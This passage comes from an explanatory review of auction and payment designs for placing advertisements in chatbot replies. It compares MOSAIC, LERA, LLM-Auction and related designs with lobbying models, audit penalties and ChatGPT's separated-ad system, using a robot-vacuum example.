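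Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) find in *LLM-Auction* that, for a similar objective, the truthful payment also depends on the logarithm of a ratio between two such sums.

With $\tau = 4$ in the vacuum example, advertiser 1 expects a value of 2.05 from the reply, pays 1.05 and keeps 1.00. Of its payment, 0.17 covers advertiser 2's loss and 0.88 covers the extra KL divergence. The user's expected loss from advertiser 1's presence is about 1.80, so the KL part of the payment equals roughly half of it. This fraction would change with another $\tau$ or another set of values, because the payment formula doesn't include the user's loss.

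The KL charge also makes a lone advertiser pay, whereas an ordinary VCG auction would charge it nothing. Soumalias and colleagues present this as a commercial advantage, since a platform would earn something from questions that attract only one bidder.

The term $F(R_{-i})$ is called the offset. Without it, payments would still be truthful, but every advertiser would have the same expected net gain, regardless of its relevance to the question. A VPN company would then have a reason to join an auction about music lessons. Its presence would dilute the instruction that generates the candidate replies, making them worse for the user and the other advertisers.

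### When an advertiser can influence the candidates

The proof takes the candidate replies as given, but advertisers write the descriptions that help produce them. Soumalias and colleagues want these descriptions to be accurate and easy to verify. They also compare the descriptions to search engine optimisation, which suggests that advertisers would work hard on them.

Suppose $\tau$ is close to zero, so that the reply with the highest total almost always wins. With replies A, B and C as candidates, advertiser 1 pays 5 for reply B, because advertiser 2 would otherwise have had reply C. Now suppose advertiser 1 describes its robot as "the only vacuum that copes with pets", and the generator responds by writing only replies A and B. Advertiser 1 still gets reply B but pays almost nothing, because the offset compares the outcome with what advertiser 2 could have had from the same candidates,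 and reply C is no longer among them.

Advertiser 1 has reported its rewards truthfully throughout. The advantage shrinks as the number of candidate replies grows, since the limit does not depend on how the platform generated them, but it could be large when there are few candidates. The platform could generate a new set for the comparison without advertiser 1's description, and reply C would probably reappear. This would require another batch of replies for every advertiser.

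### When a reply harms an advertiser that stays out

In most auctions, a company that stays out neither gains nor loses. A chatbot's reply can still harm it, for example by recommending a rival or criticising its product.

Suppose reply B criticises the cordless model and causes advertiser 2 a loss of 4. If advertiser 2 stays out of the auction, reply B wins and advertiser 2 takes that loss. If it joins and reports honestly, reply B's total falls to 8 − 4 = 4, and reply C wins with 5. Advertiser 2 must then pay 8 for displacing advertiser 1. Reply C is worth only 5 to it, so it ends up at −3. Joining was the right decision because −3 is better than −4, but the payment looks a lot like paying for protection.

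Soumalias and colleagues show that no truthful payment rule can rule out such losses in their setting. Truthfulness determines each advertiser's net gain except for a constant that the advertiser's own report cannot change. Because rewards can be arbitrarily negative, no constant is large enough to prevent every loss. They do prove that an advertiser whose reward is zero or positive for every candidate reply will not lose in expectation.

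The formula for $U_i$ implies another guarantee. If $\pi^{-i}$ is the distribution that MOSAIC would use without advertiser $i$'s rewards, then

$$U_i = \tau \log \sum_j \pi^{-i}_j e^{r_i(y_j)/\tau} \;\geq\; \sum_j \pi^{-i}_j r_i(y_j),$$

because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right side is what advertiser $i$ would expect if it stayed out. So for a fixed set of candidates, joining never makes an advertiser worse off than staying away, though it may still leave it below zero.

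This does not help a small manufacturer with no advertising budget. If it does not bid, the auction does not count its losses or charge anyone for them. The same is true of users, who do not bid either.

### MOSAIC's experiment

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers, and ran each question with 25 random seeds, for 1,250 runs. The reference model was Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from 2023, and the advertisers used the same model with an instruction to advertise. An advertiser's reward for a reply was the logarithm of the reply's probability under the advertiser's model divided by its probability under the reference model, so rewards and payments were not in dollars.

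Four candidates generated with the instruction to mention advertisers came closer to the optimal distribution than 20 generated without it, and 20 generated with it nearly matched the estimated optimum. Generating those 20 took 60.5 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 12 seconds for a single ordinary reply, although a platform could spread the work over several processors. The correlation between an advertiser's reward and its net gain was 0.8 with the offset and 0.4 without it.

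In one run, a user asks how to learn an instrument online, and the reply recommends InstaTune for its "apps, software, and games". InstaTune had described itself only as a seller of musical instruments and learning aids, so the model seems to have made up the rest, which the payment rule cannot detect.

The appendix measures a reply's usefulness to the user by how likely the reference model would be to write the same reply. By that measure, replies improved with more candidates but remained below the reference model's own. A higher $\tau$ would narrow the gap. No person judged whether the replies were helpful, and the measure is close to what the KL term already rewards.

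### Organic content as a competitor

*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Jiale Han and Xiaowu Dai, May 2026) represents the user more visibly. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Ads compete for a place in the prompt with organic (unpaid) content, such as a Wikipedia page.

Every item has a relevance score $q_i$, and Han and Dai assume that an advertisement's click rate is proportional to its score. The organic item has score $q_0$ and a value $\hat f(q_0)$ that rises with relevance. An advertiser may take part only if its bid per click is at least

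$$r_i = \frac{\hat f(q_0)}{q_i}.$$

This reserve price is higher when the organic content is better and the advertisement is less relevant. One test uses the question "What can I visit on a trip to Hawaii?" and sets $\hat f(q_0) = 2q_0^{0.8}$. The organic content scores 0.80, which makes it worth about 1.67. An airline with a score of 0.62 then needs to bid about 2.70, and a skin-care brand with a score of 0.49 needs to bid about 3.41. The airline's bid of 3 is high enough for its ad to be included, but the skin-care brand's bid of 2 is too low.

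The auction then has two versions. The first uses a softmax much like MOSAIC's to choose one item for each segment of the reply, such as a sentence. Its payments follow a formula by the economist Roger Myerson for bidders whose private information is a single number. A KL penalty discourages moving away from a baseline, but that baseline already includes the advertisements that passed the reserve price, in proportion to their relevance. With the airline and a hotel company (score 0.67) admitted, organic content makes up only 38% of the baseline. The penalty therefore cannot restore the reply the user would have had without advertising, however strong it is.

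The second version uses VCG to choose a set of items, counting the organic item's value in the total. Han and Dai prove that honest bidding is optimal, but under the payment rule as they write it, an advertiser can sometimes gain by overbidding. Suppose the organic content is worth 1.20 alone and 0.90 next to an advertisement with a score of 0.6. The reserve price is 1.20 / 0.6 = 2.00 per click, but the VCG price is only (1.20 − 0.90) / 0.6 = 0.50. An advertiser that values a click at 1.50 is excluded if it bids honestly. If it bids 2.00, it is included, pays 0.50 and gains 1.00 per click. The usual remedy is to charge at least the reserve price.

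Han and Dai compared their designs with an earlier auction by Hajiaghayi and colleagues that put an advertisement in every segment. The table gives averages over 100 trials of the Hawaii question, with the earlier auction's figures in brackets. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Version | Revenue per ad | Ads per reply | Welfare | Approximate revenue per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
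| One ad per segment, repeats allowed | 1.64 (1.13) | 2.15 (3) | 5.90 (5.00) | 3.5 (3.4) |
| One ad per segment, no repeats | 1.63 (1.06) | 1.67 (3) | 5.42 (4.48) | 2.7 (3.2) |
| Several ads chosen together | 1.07 (0.88) | 2.00 (3) | 5.99 (4.46) | 2.1 (2.6) |

Han and Dai emphasise revenue per advertisement, which rises in all three versions. But a platform earns money from whole replies, and two of the three versions earn less per reply than the older auction, so leaving out poor advertisements costs the platform money, at least in the short run.

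The replies were also more similar to ones written without advertising, which was the test of quality. This is a fairly weak test. One of the sample replies calls the airline "your trusted partner for seamless travel across the Pacific and beyond". Han and Dai suggest that future work learn the value of organic content from users' behaviour, instead of choosing the function $\hat f$ by hand, and add measures such as factual accuracy.

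### Four other designs

Xu and colleagues leave the chatbot's answer unchanged and insert labelled advertisements between its sentences or paragraphs. Because the advertisements are pre-written, the platform can check them in advance and the model cannot invent claims about the product. Advertisers bid on broad genres such as hotels or airlines and never see the conversation. The platform estimates how well each genre fits each gap, multiplies the bids by these estimates and runs a VCG auction.

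A genre is only a rough guide to what a user wants. An airline bids the same amount whether the conversation is about business class or a cheap family holiday, so its bid can differ from what the slot is really worth to it. Xu and colleagues prove that an advertiser can gain at most

$$2(\varepsilon_V + \varepsilon_C)\,\bar v$$

by misreporting. Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest error from using genres, as a fraction of the highest possible value $\bar v$, and $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest total error in the estimates of fit for any gap. If both errors were 0.05 and the highest value were 2 dollars, the limit would be 40 cents. That could be more than many advertisers stand to gain from honest bidding, so the guarantee means little unless the errors are very small.

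The auction's welfare measure counts only advertisers and the platform, and the auction must insert a fixed number of advertisements even if none fits well. The unchanged answer and the labels protect the user. This is one of the few designs tested with people. Thirty-six participants rated how well different genres fitted different places in a reply, and their average ratings correlated at about 0.66 with those of the best language models. They judged only placement, so their ratings do not show whether the advertisements led anyone to a worse choice.

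*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to including an explicit term for the user. In its example, a chatbot recommends restaurants in a food court. The platform sets how strongly the chatbot promotes each advertiser, from not at all to heavily, and looks for the combination with the highest total value to the advertisers and the user. A language model estimates the user's value. To save computation, the platform first judges many combinations by the opening words of their replies, then evaluates the promising ones using full replies.

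The platform charges VCG payments, and the payment formula must count the user among "the others." If it left her out, each advertiser's net gain would depend only on the advertisers' combined value, which would give them a reason to misreport to push the reply away from what she wants.

Liu and colleagues prove that if honest reports lead to a combination within $\varepsilon$ of the best total, no advertiser can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying, so a better search leaves less to gain from lying. The shortlist example reaches this bound, since the platform chose a reply worth 8 when the best was worth 9, and advertiser 2 gained 1 from its lie.

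Experiments with the method used two advertisers and five simulated types of customer. With larger computing budgets, its best version reached an average welfare of 190.7, compared with 187.0 for a standard search method. The platform would choose one combination for the next hour or day, so the user term is an average over many customers. A combination that suits most of them could still serve some badly.

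*LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the chatbot's model to help decide whether to show an ad. A quick text comparison, weighted by bids, first reduces the advertisers to a shortlist. The model then gives a probability to each shortlisted advertiser and to showing no ad. The auction multiplies each advertiser's probability by its bid, and gives the no-ad option a fixed bid of 1. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have both got it onto the shortlist and won the final round. Because this payment accounts for both stages, the auction avoids the gap in Han and Dai's rule. Sun and colleagues prove that honest bidding is optimal if clicks are independent of an advertiser's value per click and the advertiser's estimate of that value is right on average.

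The fixed bid of 1 is weak protection. If the model gives 60% to inserting nothing and 10% to an advertisement, a bid of more than 6 is enough to insert the advertisement anyway. The experiments did not test this, because every advertiser bid 1. On 240 test questions with 100 invented advertisers, the system chose the intended advertiser up to 98.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the text comparison alone. The largest model did slightly worse than a medium-sized one, mainly because it sometimes inserted nothing, which counted as a mistake.

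Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba train the chatbot's model to respond to bids directly. Its prompt contains the candidate advertisements and their bids, and training rewards replies for which bids multiplied by predicted clicks are high. The training objective represents the user through a KL penalty and a second penalty for too many advertisements or bad formatting.

Zhao et al. thought the truthful payment would take too much computation, so advertisers pay their own bids for each click. Quasilinear bidders, who maximise value minus payment, then do best to bid below their true values. Zhao et al. prove that bidding truthfully is still optimal for bidders who maximise value subject to a target return.

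In simulations, their system earned 60% more per question than MOSAIC while inserting fewer ads. But the comparison kept bids fixed and charged winners what they had bid, although their theory predicts that quasilinear bidders would bid less under that rule. Another language model simulated the users' clicks. In a small comparison with people, its choices matched theirs more often than chance.

None of these tests measured whether real people made better or worse decisions after reading the sponsored replies.

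| Design | Payment rule | Guarantee for bidders | Stand-in for the user | Real users tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token auction (Dütting and colleagues) | Counterpart of the second price for each token | A higher bid never moves the text away from the bidder's wishes, if its model is honest | None | No |
| MOSAIC (Soumalias and colleagues) | VCG payment over fixed candidates | Honest rewards are optimal; descriptions not covered | KL divergence from the reference model | No |
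| Organic competitor (Han and Dai) | Myerson payments or VCG | Proof of truthfulness for both, with a gap at the reserve price in the VCG version | Value of organic content, based on its relevance | No |
| Ad insertion (Xu and colleagues) | VCG on genre bids | Limited gain from misreporting | Unchanged answer, labels and estimates of fit | 36 people rated placement |
| Multi-fidelity VCG (Liu and colleagues) | Approximate VCG | Gain from misreporting no larger than the search error | A language model's estimate of user value | No |
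| LERA (Sun and colleagues) | Higher of two threshold bids | Truthful if clicks and values are independent and estimates unbiased | Option to insert nothing, with a fixed bid of 1 | No |
| LLM-Auction (Zhao and colleagues) | Winners pay their own bids | Not truthful for quasilinear bidders | KL penalty and a penalty for too many advertisements | Small check of simulated clicks |

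## The case against relying on payments: truthful bids can buy harmful replies

Only one of the seven auctions in the table above puts an estimate of the user's own benefit into the total, and it gets that estimate from another language model. People who would rather not rely on payments see this as the central weakness of the whole approach. Their argument runs as follows:

1. VCG maximises only the values it counts.
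2. The user's value is not among them.
3. An advertiser may value a reply because it misleads her. Some of the profit on the robot vacuum comes from people who would have been happier with a cheaper machine.
4. An honest bid can therefore reveal exactly how much the advertiser gains from misleading her, and the more it gains, the likelier it is to win.

The first two premises describe VCG without a user term. The third is about advertisers, and it holds for only some of them.

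### Why the harm has no limit

The single-item example from Parker and colleagues already showed that VCG sets no limit on the harm to outsiders. Suppose the highest bidder has private value $v_i$, and its win changes everyone else's welfare by $-(v_i + L)$, where the loss $L$ can be arbitrarily large. The bidder still wins, and total welfare is $-L$.

This worst case doesn't show how often auctions go badly, which depends on whether the advertisers with the most to gain also do the most harm. Suppose the advertisers' gains from winning are spread evenly between 0 and 10 dollars, and each does 1.50 dollars of harm for every dollar it gains. With two bidders, the winner gains 6.67 dollars on average, and total welfare averages −3.33 dollars. With nine bidders, those averages are 9 dollars and −4.50 dollars. More competition makes things worse in this example because the winner tends to gain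 more and therefore do more harm. If the best products also earned the highest profits, competition would help the user instead.

The harms Parker and colleagues describe also extend well beyond the person who sees the advertisement. Their examples include textile waste from fast fashion, political polarisation, and the loss of herd immunity when people buy scam medicines. Even a perfect measure of the user's welfare would leave out most of these harms.

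### Why users cannot simply bid

Letting the user bid would favour richer people and require her to decide what messages are worth to her before reading them. Parker and colleagues add that other people's deals can affect her in unlimited ways, and she can't take part in an auction for each of them.

Some information is also what economists call a credence good, meaning the buyer may not know its quality even after using it. The owner of the robot vacuum will eventually notice cat hair on the carpet, but someone who took a chatbot's advice about a pension or a food supplement may never learn whether it was any good.

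A software agent could bid for her to save her the effort, but it would need accurate information about how much each reply was worth to her. With that information, it could answer her question itself instead of bidding.

### Several principals, one agent

Economists studied this kind of influence long before chatbots. They call the parties who want something done "principals", and a decision-maker whom several of them try to influence a "common agent". Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, modelled the situation as an auction in which each bidder submits a menu of offers. Bidder $i$ offers a payment $f_i(s)$ for each action $s$ that the agent might take. The agent then chooses the action that maximises

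$$\sum_i f_i(s) - d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the agent's own cost or distaste for the action. Each bidder pays whatever it offered for the chosen action. The model covers construction contracts, bribes to officials and even tips to waiters.

Because bidders pay their own offers, they have no single best strategy, and some equilibria are wasteful. In one example, two bidders would get a combined value of 12 from splitting an object. If each expects the other to bid only for the whole object, neither bids for a part, and the object goes to one bidder who values it at 8.

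Bernheim and Whinston focus on equilibria in which bidders make what they call truthful offers, though they don't mean truthful in the VCG sense. For each action, a bidder offers the amount that would leave it exactly as well off as it is under the chosen action, or nothing if the action would leave it worse off even for free. In these equilibria, the agent always picks the action with the highest total value to the bidders and itself. These are also essentially the only equilibria that hold up when bidders can talk to each other and make side agreements.

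Suppose the platform in the vacuum example has no preference about what it recommends. Advertiser 2 offers 5 for the cordless model and advertiser 1 offers 5 for the robot. The platform is indifferent between the offers and, in equilibrium, chooses the robot. It earns 5 and advertiser 1 keeps 3, as under VCG. Bernheim and Whinston prove that bidders' gains always match those under VCG when there are two bidders and the agent, here the platform, has no preferences of its own.

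So a VCG auction that leaves out the user gives her the same reply as open lobbying would. Unlike the lobbying model, the auction doesn't require advertisers to know each other's values, but that doesn't help her.

In the model, the agent also earns more when the bidders disagree. With two bidders, its income is the sum of what each would gain from its own favourite action, minus the most they could gain together from a single action. For the vacuum manufacturers, that is 8 + 5 − 8 = 5. For an airline and a resort that each value the same reply about Hawaii at 6, it is 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. A platform would therefore earn the most from questions where advertisers want different answers, which are often the questions where people most need an impartial one.

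### What lobbying adds

Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, applied the menu auction to trade policy. Organised industries offer campaign contributions that depend on the tariffs a government sets. The government wants the money but also cares about the public, so it maximises

$$\sum_{i \in L} C_i(s) + a\,W(s),$$

where $L$ is the set of organised groups, $C_i$ is group $i$'s contribution, $W$ is the welfare of the whole population and $a$ is the weight on it. In a truthful equilibrium, each group's contribution rises dollar for dollar with its members' welfare $W_i$ wherever it offers anything, so the chosen policy maximises

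$$\sum_{i \in L} W_i(s) + a\,W(s).$$

The members of an organised group count once through its contributions and again as part of the public, so they have a total weight of $1 + a$, while everyone else has a weight of $a$. Organised industries get protection from imports, while unorganised ones face policies that lower the price of what they sell. According to *Efficient Choice Among Domestic and Trade Policies in the Grossman-Helpman Interest-Group Model*, the distortion disappears if $a$ is infinite, if everybody belongs to an organised group or if nobody does.

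For a chatbot, the advertisers are the organised groups and general welfare is $U + \sum_i v_i$, the user's value plus theirs. The platform then maximises $aU + (1 + a)\sum_i v_i$. Dividing by $1 + a$ gives a user weight of

$$w = \frac{a}{1 + a},$$

which is below 1 however much the platform cares about general welfare. If it cares about a dollar of general welfare as much as a dollar of revenue, $a$ is 1 and $w$ is 0.5. That is exactly the weight at which the robot and the cordless model tie. A platform that cares any less will recommend the robot.

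Real governments seem to do much better than that. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in a study also called *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to American non-tariff trade barriers in 1983. They estimated that the government put a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which corresponds to $w = 0.98$. They still rejected the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

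We shouldn't expect the same of a chatbot platform. Like a government, it makes decisions that affect many people, only some of whom pay to influence them, but governments face elections. *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman, 2000) describes a later model in which political parties give more weight to welfare when more voters understand the issues and when campaign spending is less effective at swaying the rest. A chatbot's user usually asks because she doesn't understand the issue, and her only way to hold the platform accountable is to stop using it.

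Tariffs are also public, so journalists and opposition parties can study them, whereas a chatbot's reply may reach only one person. Goldberg and Maggi's estimates imply that most American voters belonged to some organised group, so many people harmed by one lobby had another to represent them. No advertiser has the job of representing the user, although the interests of one selling a good, cheap vacuum may happen to match the user's.

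Another difference is that a tariff binds everyone, while a user can ignore a recommendation. Paid advice may be a better comparison. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models companies that compete to influence the advisers people rely on for financial products and health services. In the model, commissions are useful in one way: they make the adviser respond to suppliers' incentives as well as to the customer's needs. A supplier with lower costs can afford a higher commission, and steering more customers to it may be efficient. Disclosure has a drawback, because customers who see a commission may lose confidence in the product. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* notes that a hidden kickback has no such effect because customers don't see it.

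### The reply from the payments side

Someone who favours payments can accept all of this and reply that they never proposed this kind of auction. The unbounded-harm proof works only if the auction omits or underestimates the harm. Once the total includes the user's value, her possible loss is limited.

However, the limit applies only to the platform's estimate of her loss. With a user weight of 1, the robot wins if the platform estimates that reply is worth more than 4 to her. If the estimate is 5, the robot wins whether the true value is 1 or −1,000.

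Parker and colleagues accept that VCG can maximise everyone's welfare when it counts everyone's values, but they object on practical grounds. Estimating the wider effects of every message is expensive for a platform, and they think platforms have repeatedly shown that they will put engagement ahead of welfare. Their objection seems right insofar as the theorem alone can't settle the dispute. Both sides want advertisers to pay for harm, but they disagree about who should have to estimate the harm, and when.

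### Audits with penalties

Under Parker and colleagues' proposal, the platform runs an ordinary auction, then investigates some of the advertisers and fines those that did harm. An advertiser that knows its product is bad will take the expected fine into account before bidding, so the platform doesn't have to assess every advertisement in advance. To impose an average penalty of $r$ while auditing only a fraction $\pi$ of advertisers, the platform charges $r/\pi$ to those it audits.

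They study two versions:

| | Participant audit | Recipient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who may face a penalty | Every advertiser that bids | Only advertisers that win |
| Best policy in a VCG auction | Bid the true value or stay out | Bid the true value minus the expected penalty, or stay out |
| Effect on harmful advertisers | Some stay out | They bid less or stay out |

In a participant audit, the expected penalty doesn't depend on how much the advertiser bids. It works like an entry fee that is higher for more harmful advertisers. An advertiser enters only if it expects to gain at least as much from the auction as the fee, and once it has entered, the fee doesn't affect how much it should bid. So if honest bidding was an equilibrium without the audit, it remains one among the advertisers who take part.

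If there are enough slots for everybody, the best penalty equals the harm, and it keeps out exactly the advertisers that do more harm than good. With competition, it can be worth keeping out even advertisers that do some good overall, because they may take the place of better ones. Suppose there is one slot and two equally common types of advertiser, one of which contributes more to total welfare but bids less. With two bidders, the platform should exclude the higher-bidding type if it contributes less than two thirds as much as the other. With eight bidders, the platform should exclude it if it contributes less than 99.6% as much, because a better advertiser is almost certain to be available.

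Under a recipient audit, an advertiser expects to pay for the harm to the user, so it subtracts that amount from its bid. Compared with the unsponsored reply, the robot leaves the user 9 worse off and the cordless model leaves her 3 worse off. Advertiser 1 would gain 8 from winning and expect a penalty of 9, so it stays out. Advertiser 2 bids 5 − 3 = 2, wins at a price of zero and expects a penalty of 3. The reply and advertiser 2's total expected payment are the same as in the auction with a user term.

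The platform could run the auction without knowing the 9 or the 3, but it has to discover them in an audit. It also can no longer tell whether a low bid means the advertiser has little to gain or expects a large fine.

### The Community Notes simulation

To get a rough idea of the benefits, Parker and colleagues simulated auctions using 11,853 posts from X (formerly Twitter) that had Community Notes, which are user-written comments on whether a post is misleading. Other users rate how helpful each note is. Parker and colleagues used these notes and ratings to estimate each post's harm or benefit, and counted every like, reply, repost or click as worth a dollar to the advertiser.

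Two earlier estimates of the cost of online advertising to viewers set the scale of the harm: $1.53 per thousand views of spam and $0.54 per interaction with a targeted advertisement. At roughly that scale, participant audits raised welfare by $20 a month per winning advertisement, and recipient audits raised it by $52. These gains total $1.8 million and $4.6 million a month for 89,000 advertisements, roughly the number of political advertisements published on Facebook each month in a period of 2018. With harms about three and a half times as large, the totals were $38 million for participant audits and $55 million for recipient audits.

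Parker and colleagues estimate the gain at around 1–10 million dollars a month and call the figure illustrative. Even that description may overstate its reliability, because many of the posts were probably not advertisements, Community Notes mostly capture misinformation, and the calculation combines posts from one platform with a count of advertisements from another.

A bigger problem is that the simulated audits never made a mistake. For recipient audits, the simulation ranked posts by their value plus their effect on others, so these audits were bound to do best. The simulation estimates the gain from perfect penalties, but it doesn't show whether real audits would capture any of that gain.

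### When audits make things worse

Parker and colleagues give an example of how inaccurate audits can fail. A small company would gain 1 from winning and would benefit others by 1. A large company would gain 2 and harm others by 3. The platform audits one advertiser in ten. When it audits the harmful company, it penalises it 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the beneficial one.

The harmful company drops out only if the penalty is above 2 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 40, but the beneficial company drops out once it exceeds 1 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 25. Below 25, both take part and the harmful company outbids the other. Between 25 and 40, only the harmful company remains, and above 40, neither does. The beneficial company therefore cannot win at any penalty. It could win only if audits penalised the harmful company more than twice as often as the beneficial one, because the harmful company has twice as much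 to gain.

The penalty of 40 is also 20 times what the harmful company stands to gain. Fines that large may be impractical, and they would hurt small firms and anyone who dislikes risk the most. More frequent or more accurate audits would allow smaller fines but cost more. Parker and colleagues also warn that powerful institutions can retaliate against people who publish inconvenient information, which has the same effect as an audit that punishes the wrong side.

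Meta already charges some suspected scammers more. Citing internal documents, Horwitz and Tham reported for Reuters that Meta bans advertisers only if its systems are at least 95% certain they are committing fraud, and charges higher rates to those it suspects with less certainty. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* describes these "penalty bids" as an attempt to reduce scams by making them more expensive. One document put Meta's revenue from higher-risk scam advertisements at about 7 billion dollars a year. A Meta spokesman, quoted in Search Engine Journal, said the company's internal estimates were "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate advertisements.

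This is closer to a user term than to an audit, since Meta sets the charge before the sale, based on a prediction. Meta also collects the penalty, so it earns more from a suspected scammer that still wins. Audits could create the same problem, so an audit scheme should probably send the fines elsewhere.

### What an audit of a chatbot's reply would need to show

Community Notes depend on many people seeing the same post. A chatbot's reply is usually private, and its reader may not know that anyone paid to influence it, so an auditor can't just wait for complaints.

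Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a change from what the model would have produced without the intervention. For a product $x$, a user $u$ and a context $c$, it is

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c),$$

where $do(\pi)$ means applying the commercial intervention and $do(\varnothing)$ means applying none. They want users or auditors to be able to identify the intervention, estimate its effect and contest it.

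The auditor can learn little about this difference from a single reply. If the reference model already recommends the robot to one user in twenty, one recommendation doesn't prove that anyone steered the model. The auditor has to generate many replies to the same question, with and without the advertiser's influence. A handful would be enough to detect a jump from 5% to 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 435 replies of each kind. Generating that many is practical for an occasional audit, but only if the platform has kept the exact model, the conversation and every advertiser's input.

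Counting product names would also miss some steering. Qiu and Mei distinguish mentions of a product from changes in how a reply frames the options, which are much harder to see. For example, a reply could favour the robot by not mentioning cat hair. An auditor would have to notice the omission and compare the reply with an unsponsored one.

The auditor must then decide who is responsible. The model might favour the robot because the manufacturer paid, because the platform has its own interest in the sale, or because someone planted flattering descriptions on the web. Qiu and Mei point out that these causes can look the same from outside but call for different remedies. With several advertisers in one auction, the auditor would also have to remove each one in turn to see its effect.

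Even an advertiser that did pay may not have caused the harm. Fining InstaTune for the apps and games in MOSAIC's experiment, for example, would punish it for something the model seems to have made up. Parker and colleagues assume that each bidder knows its own effect on others, which is reasonable for a fixed advertisement that the bidder wrote. In a chatbot, the effect depends on what the model writes and on who is asking. If an advertiser can't predict either one, it can't adjust its bid properly and may stay out of the auction even if its product is good.

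Finally, the auditor has to quantify the harm, which was also the problem with the user term. Waiting helps, since by then the user may have returned the vacuum or bought another one. It would also help if the platform wrote and stored an answer before any advertiser could influence it, but then the platform could simply give the user that answer.

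## The case for separation: keep payments out of the answer

A platform that stores an unsponsored answer for its auditors could show that answer to the user and sell a labelled box beneath it. Advertisers would bid for the box, and their bids could not change the answer. Supporters argue that this removes the conflict between advertisers and the user, whereas charging advertisers for influencing the answer makes them pay but leaves the conflict in place.

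The main attraction of separation is that it requires less information. A user term and an audit both need a dollar figure for the harm that a changed answer does. If payments never change the answer, nobody has to estimate that figure or decide how much weight to give it. Separation also avoids several of MOSAIC's problems. The auction compares a short list of finished advertisements, so it can find the best one exactly. An advertiser can't lower its bill by writing a description that keeps its rival's best reply off the list. A small manufacturer with no advertising budget can still be recommended if its product deserves it.

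The advertisement itself can still mislead the user. In the vacuum example, suppose she reads reply A, which recommends the cheap corded machine, and a labelled advertisement below it changes her mind one time in four. The advertising space is then worth a quarter as much to each advertiser as a steered reply would be.

| Arrangement | User | Advertisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A, no advertisement | 10 | 0 | 10 |
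| Reply A with an advertisement for the robot | 7.75 | 2 | 9.75 |
| Reply A with an advertisement for the cordless model | 9.25 | 1.25 | 10.50 |
| Reply steered to the robot (B) | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Reply steered to the cordless model (C) | 7 | 5 | 12 |

An auction that counts only bids sells the space to the robot's maker for 1.25. The user's expected loss falls from 9 to 2.25, but the auction still picks the advertisement that is worse for her. With a user term, the cordless model would win the space at a price of 0.75. So a platform can keep payments out of the answer and also charge for the harm that advertisements do. That harm should be easier to estimate here, because an advertisement is a fixed text that many people see.

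Separation also has a drawback, because steering the reply to the cordless model would produce a total of 12, more than any arrangement with a separate advertisement. But the user would get only 7 of that, less than she gets from an honest answer with either advertisement below it. How much she gains from separation depends on how often people follow a labelled advertisement instead of the answer they have just read. If they always did, she would lose as much as she does from a steered reply.

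### How ChatGPT's advertising works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", a rule it calls answer independence. It also promised to label ads as sponsored and separate them visually from the answer. Adults on the free tier and the cheap "Go" tier may see ads, while subscribers to more expensive plans do not. Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages.

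According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements appear below the replies. Each has a headline, a short description, an image and a link. Advertisers can suggest which conversations suit their product, but their suggestions do not guarantee a place in any particular conversation.

OpenAI gave a technical account of the system in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports the main steps:

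1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks for advertisements that might match.
2. A language model trained for the job interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks assess each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply targeting rules and advertisers' budgets, and remove duplicates.
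4. An auction tool, rather than the language model, sets the placement and the price.
5. A last check can drop an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the advertisement.

The services, models and code that do this are separate from those that write the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) also describes a custom language model that coordinates the process.

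The detail about lateness is useful evidence. If ChatGPT sends its answer whether or not the advertising system has finished, the answer can't depend on who won the auction for that reply. This is better than a promise alone, although it still relies on OpenAI's description of its own system. It also covers only what happens while ChatGPT is answering, not how OpenAI trained the answering model.

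### How the auction relates to VCG

OpenAI's help page calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" but gives no formula. In the usual version, each advertiser bids an amount $b_i$ per click, and the platform predicts the probability $q_i$ that the user will click. The advertiser with the highest $b_i q_i$ wins. If advertiser 1 wins and advertiser 2 is the runner-up, the price per click is

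$$\frac{b_2\, q_2}{q_1},$$

which is the lowest bid that would still have won.

Suppose the robot's maker bids $4 a click and has a 2% chance of a click, for an expected 8 cents each time the advertisement appears. The cordless model's maker bids $3 and has a 4% chance, for 12 cents. It wins and pays 0.08 / 0.04 = $2 a click, or 8 cents per appearance on average. The robot's maker loses the same 8 cents by not appearing, so this is the VCG payment. Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, make the general point that with one space for sale, VCG reduces to a second-price auction on "effective" values, which are each advertiser's value multiplied by its conversion rate.

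The equivalence depends on there being only one ad space. With two, the winner of the better space might gain by bidding less and taking the other at a lower price, which VCG prices would prevent. The equivalence also assumes that bidders are quasilinear, which is less plausible as OpenAI moves towards bidding for outcomes.

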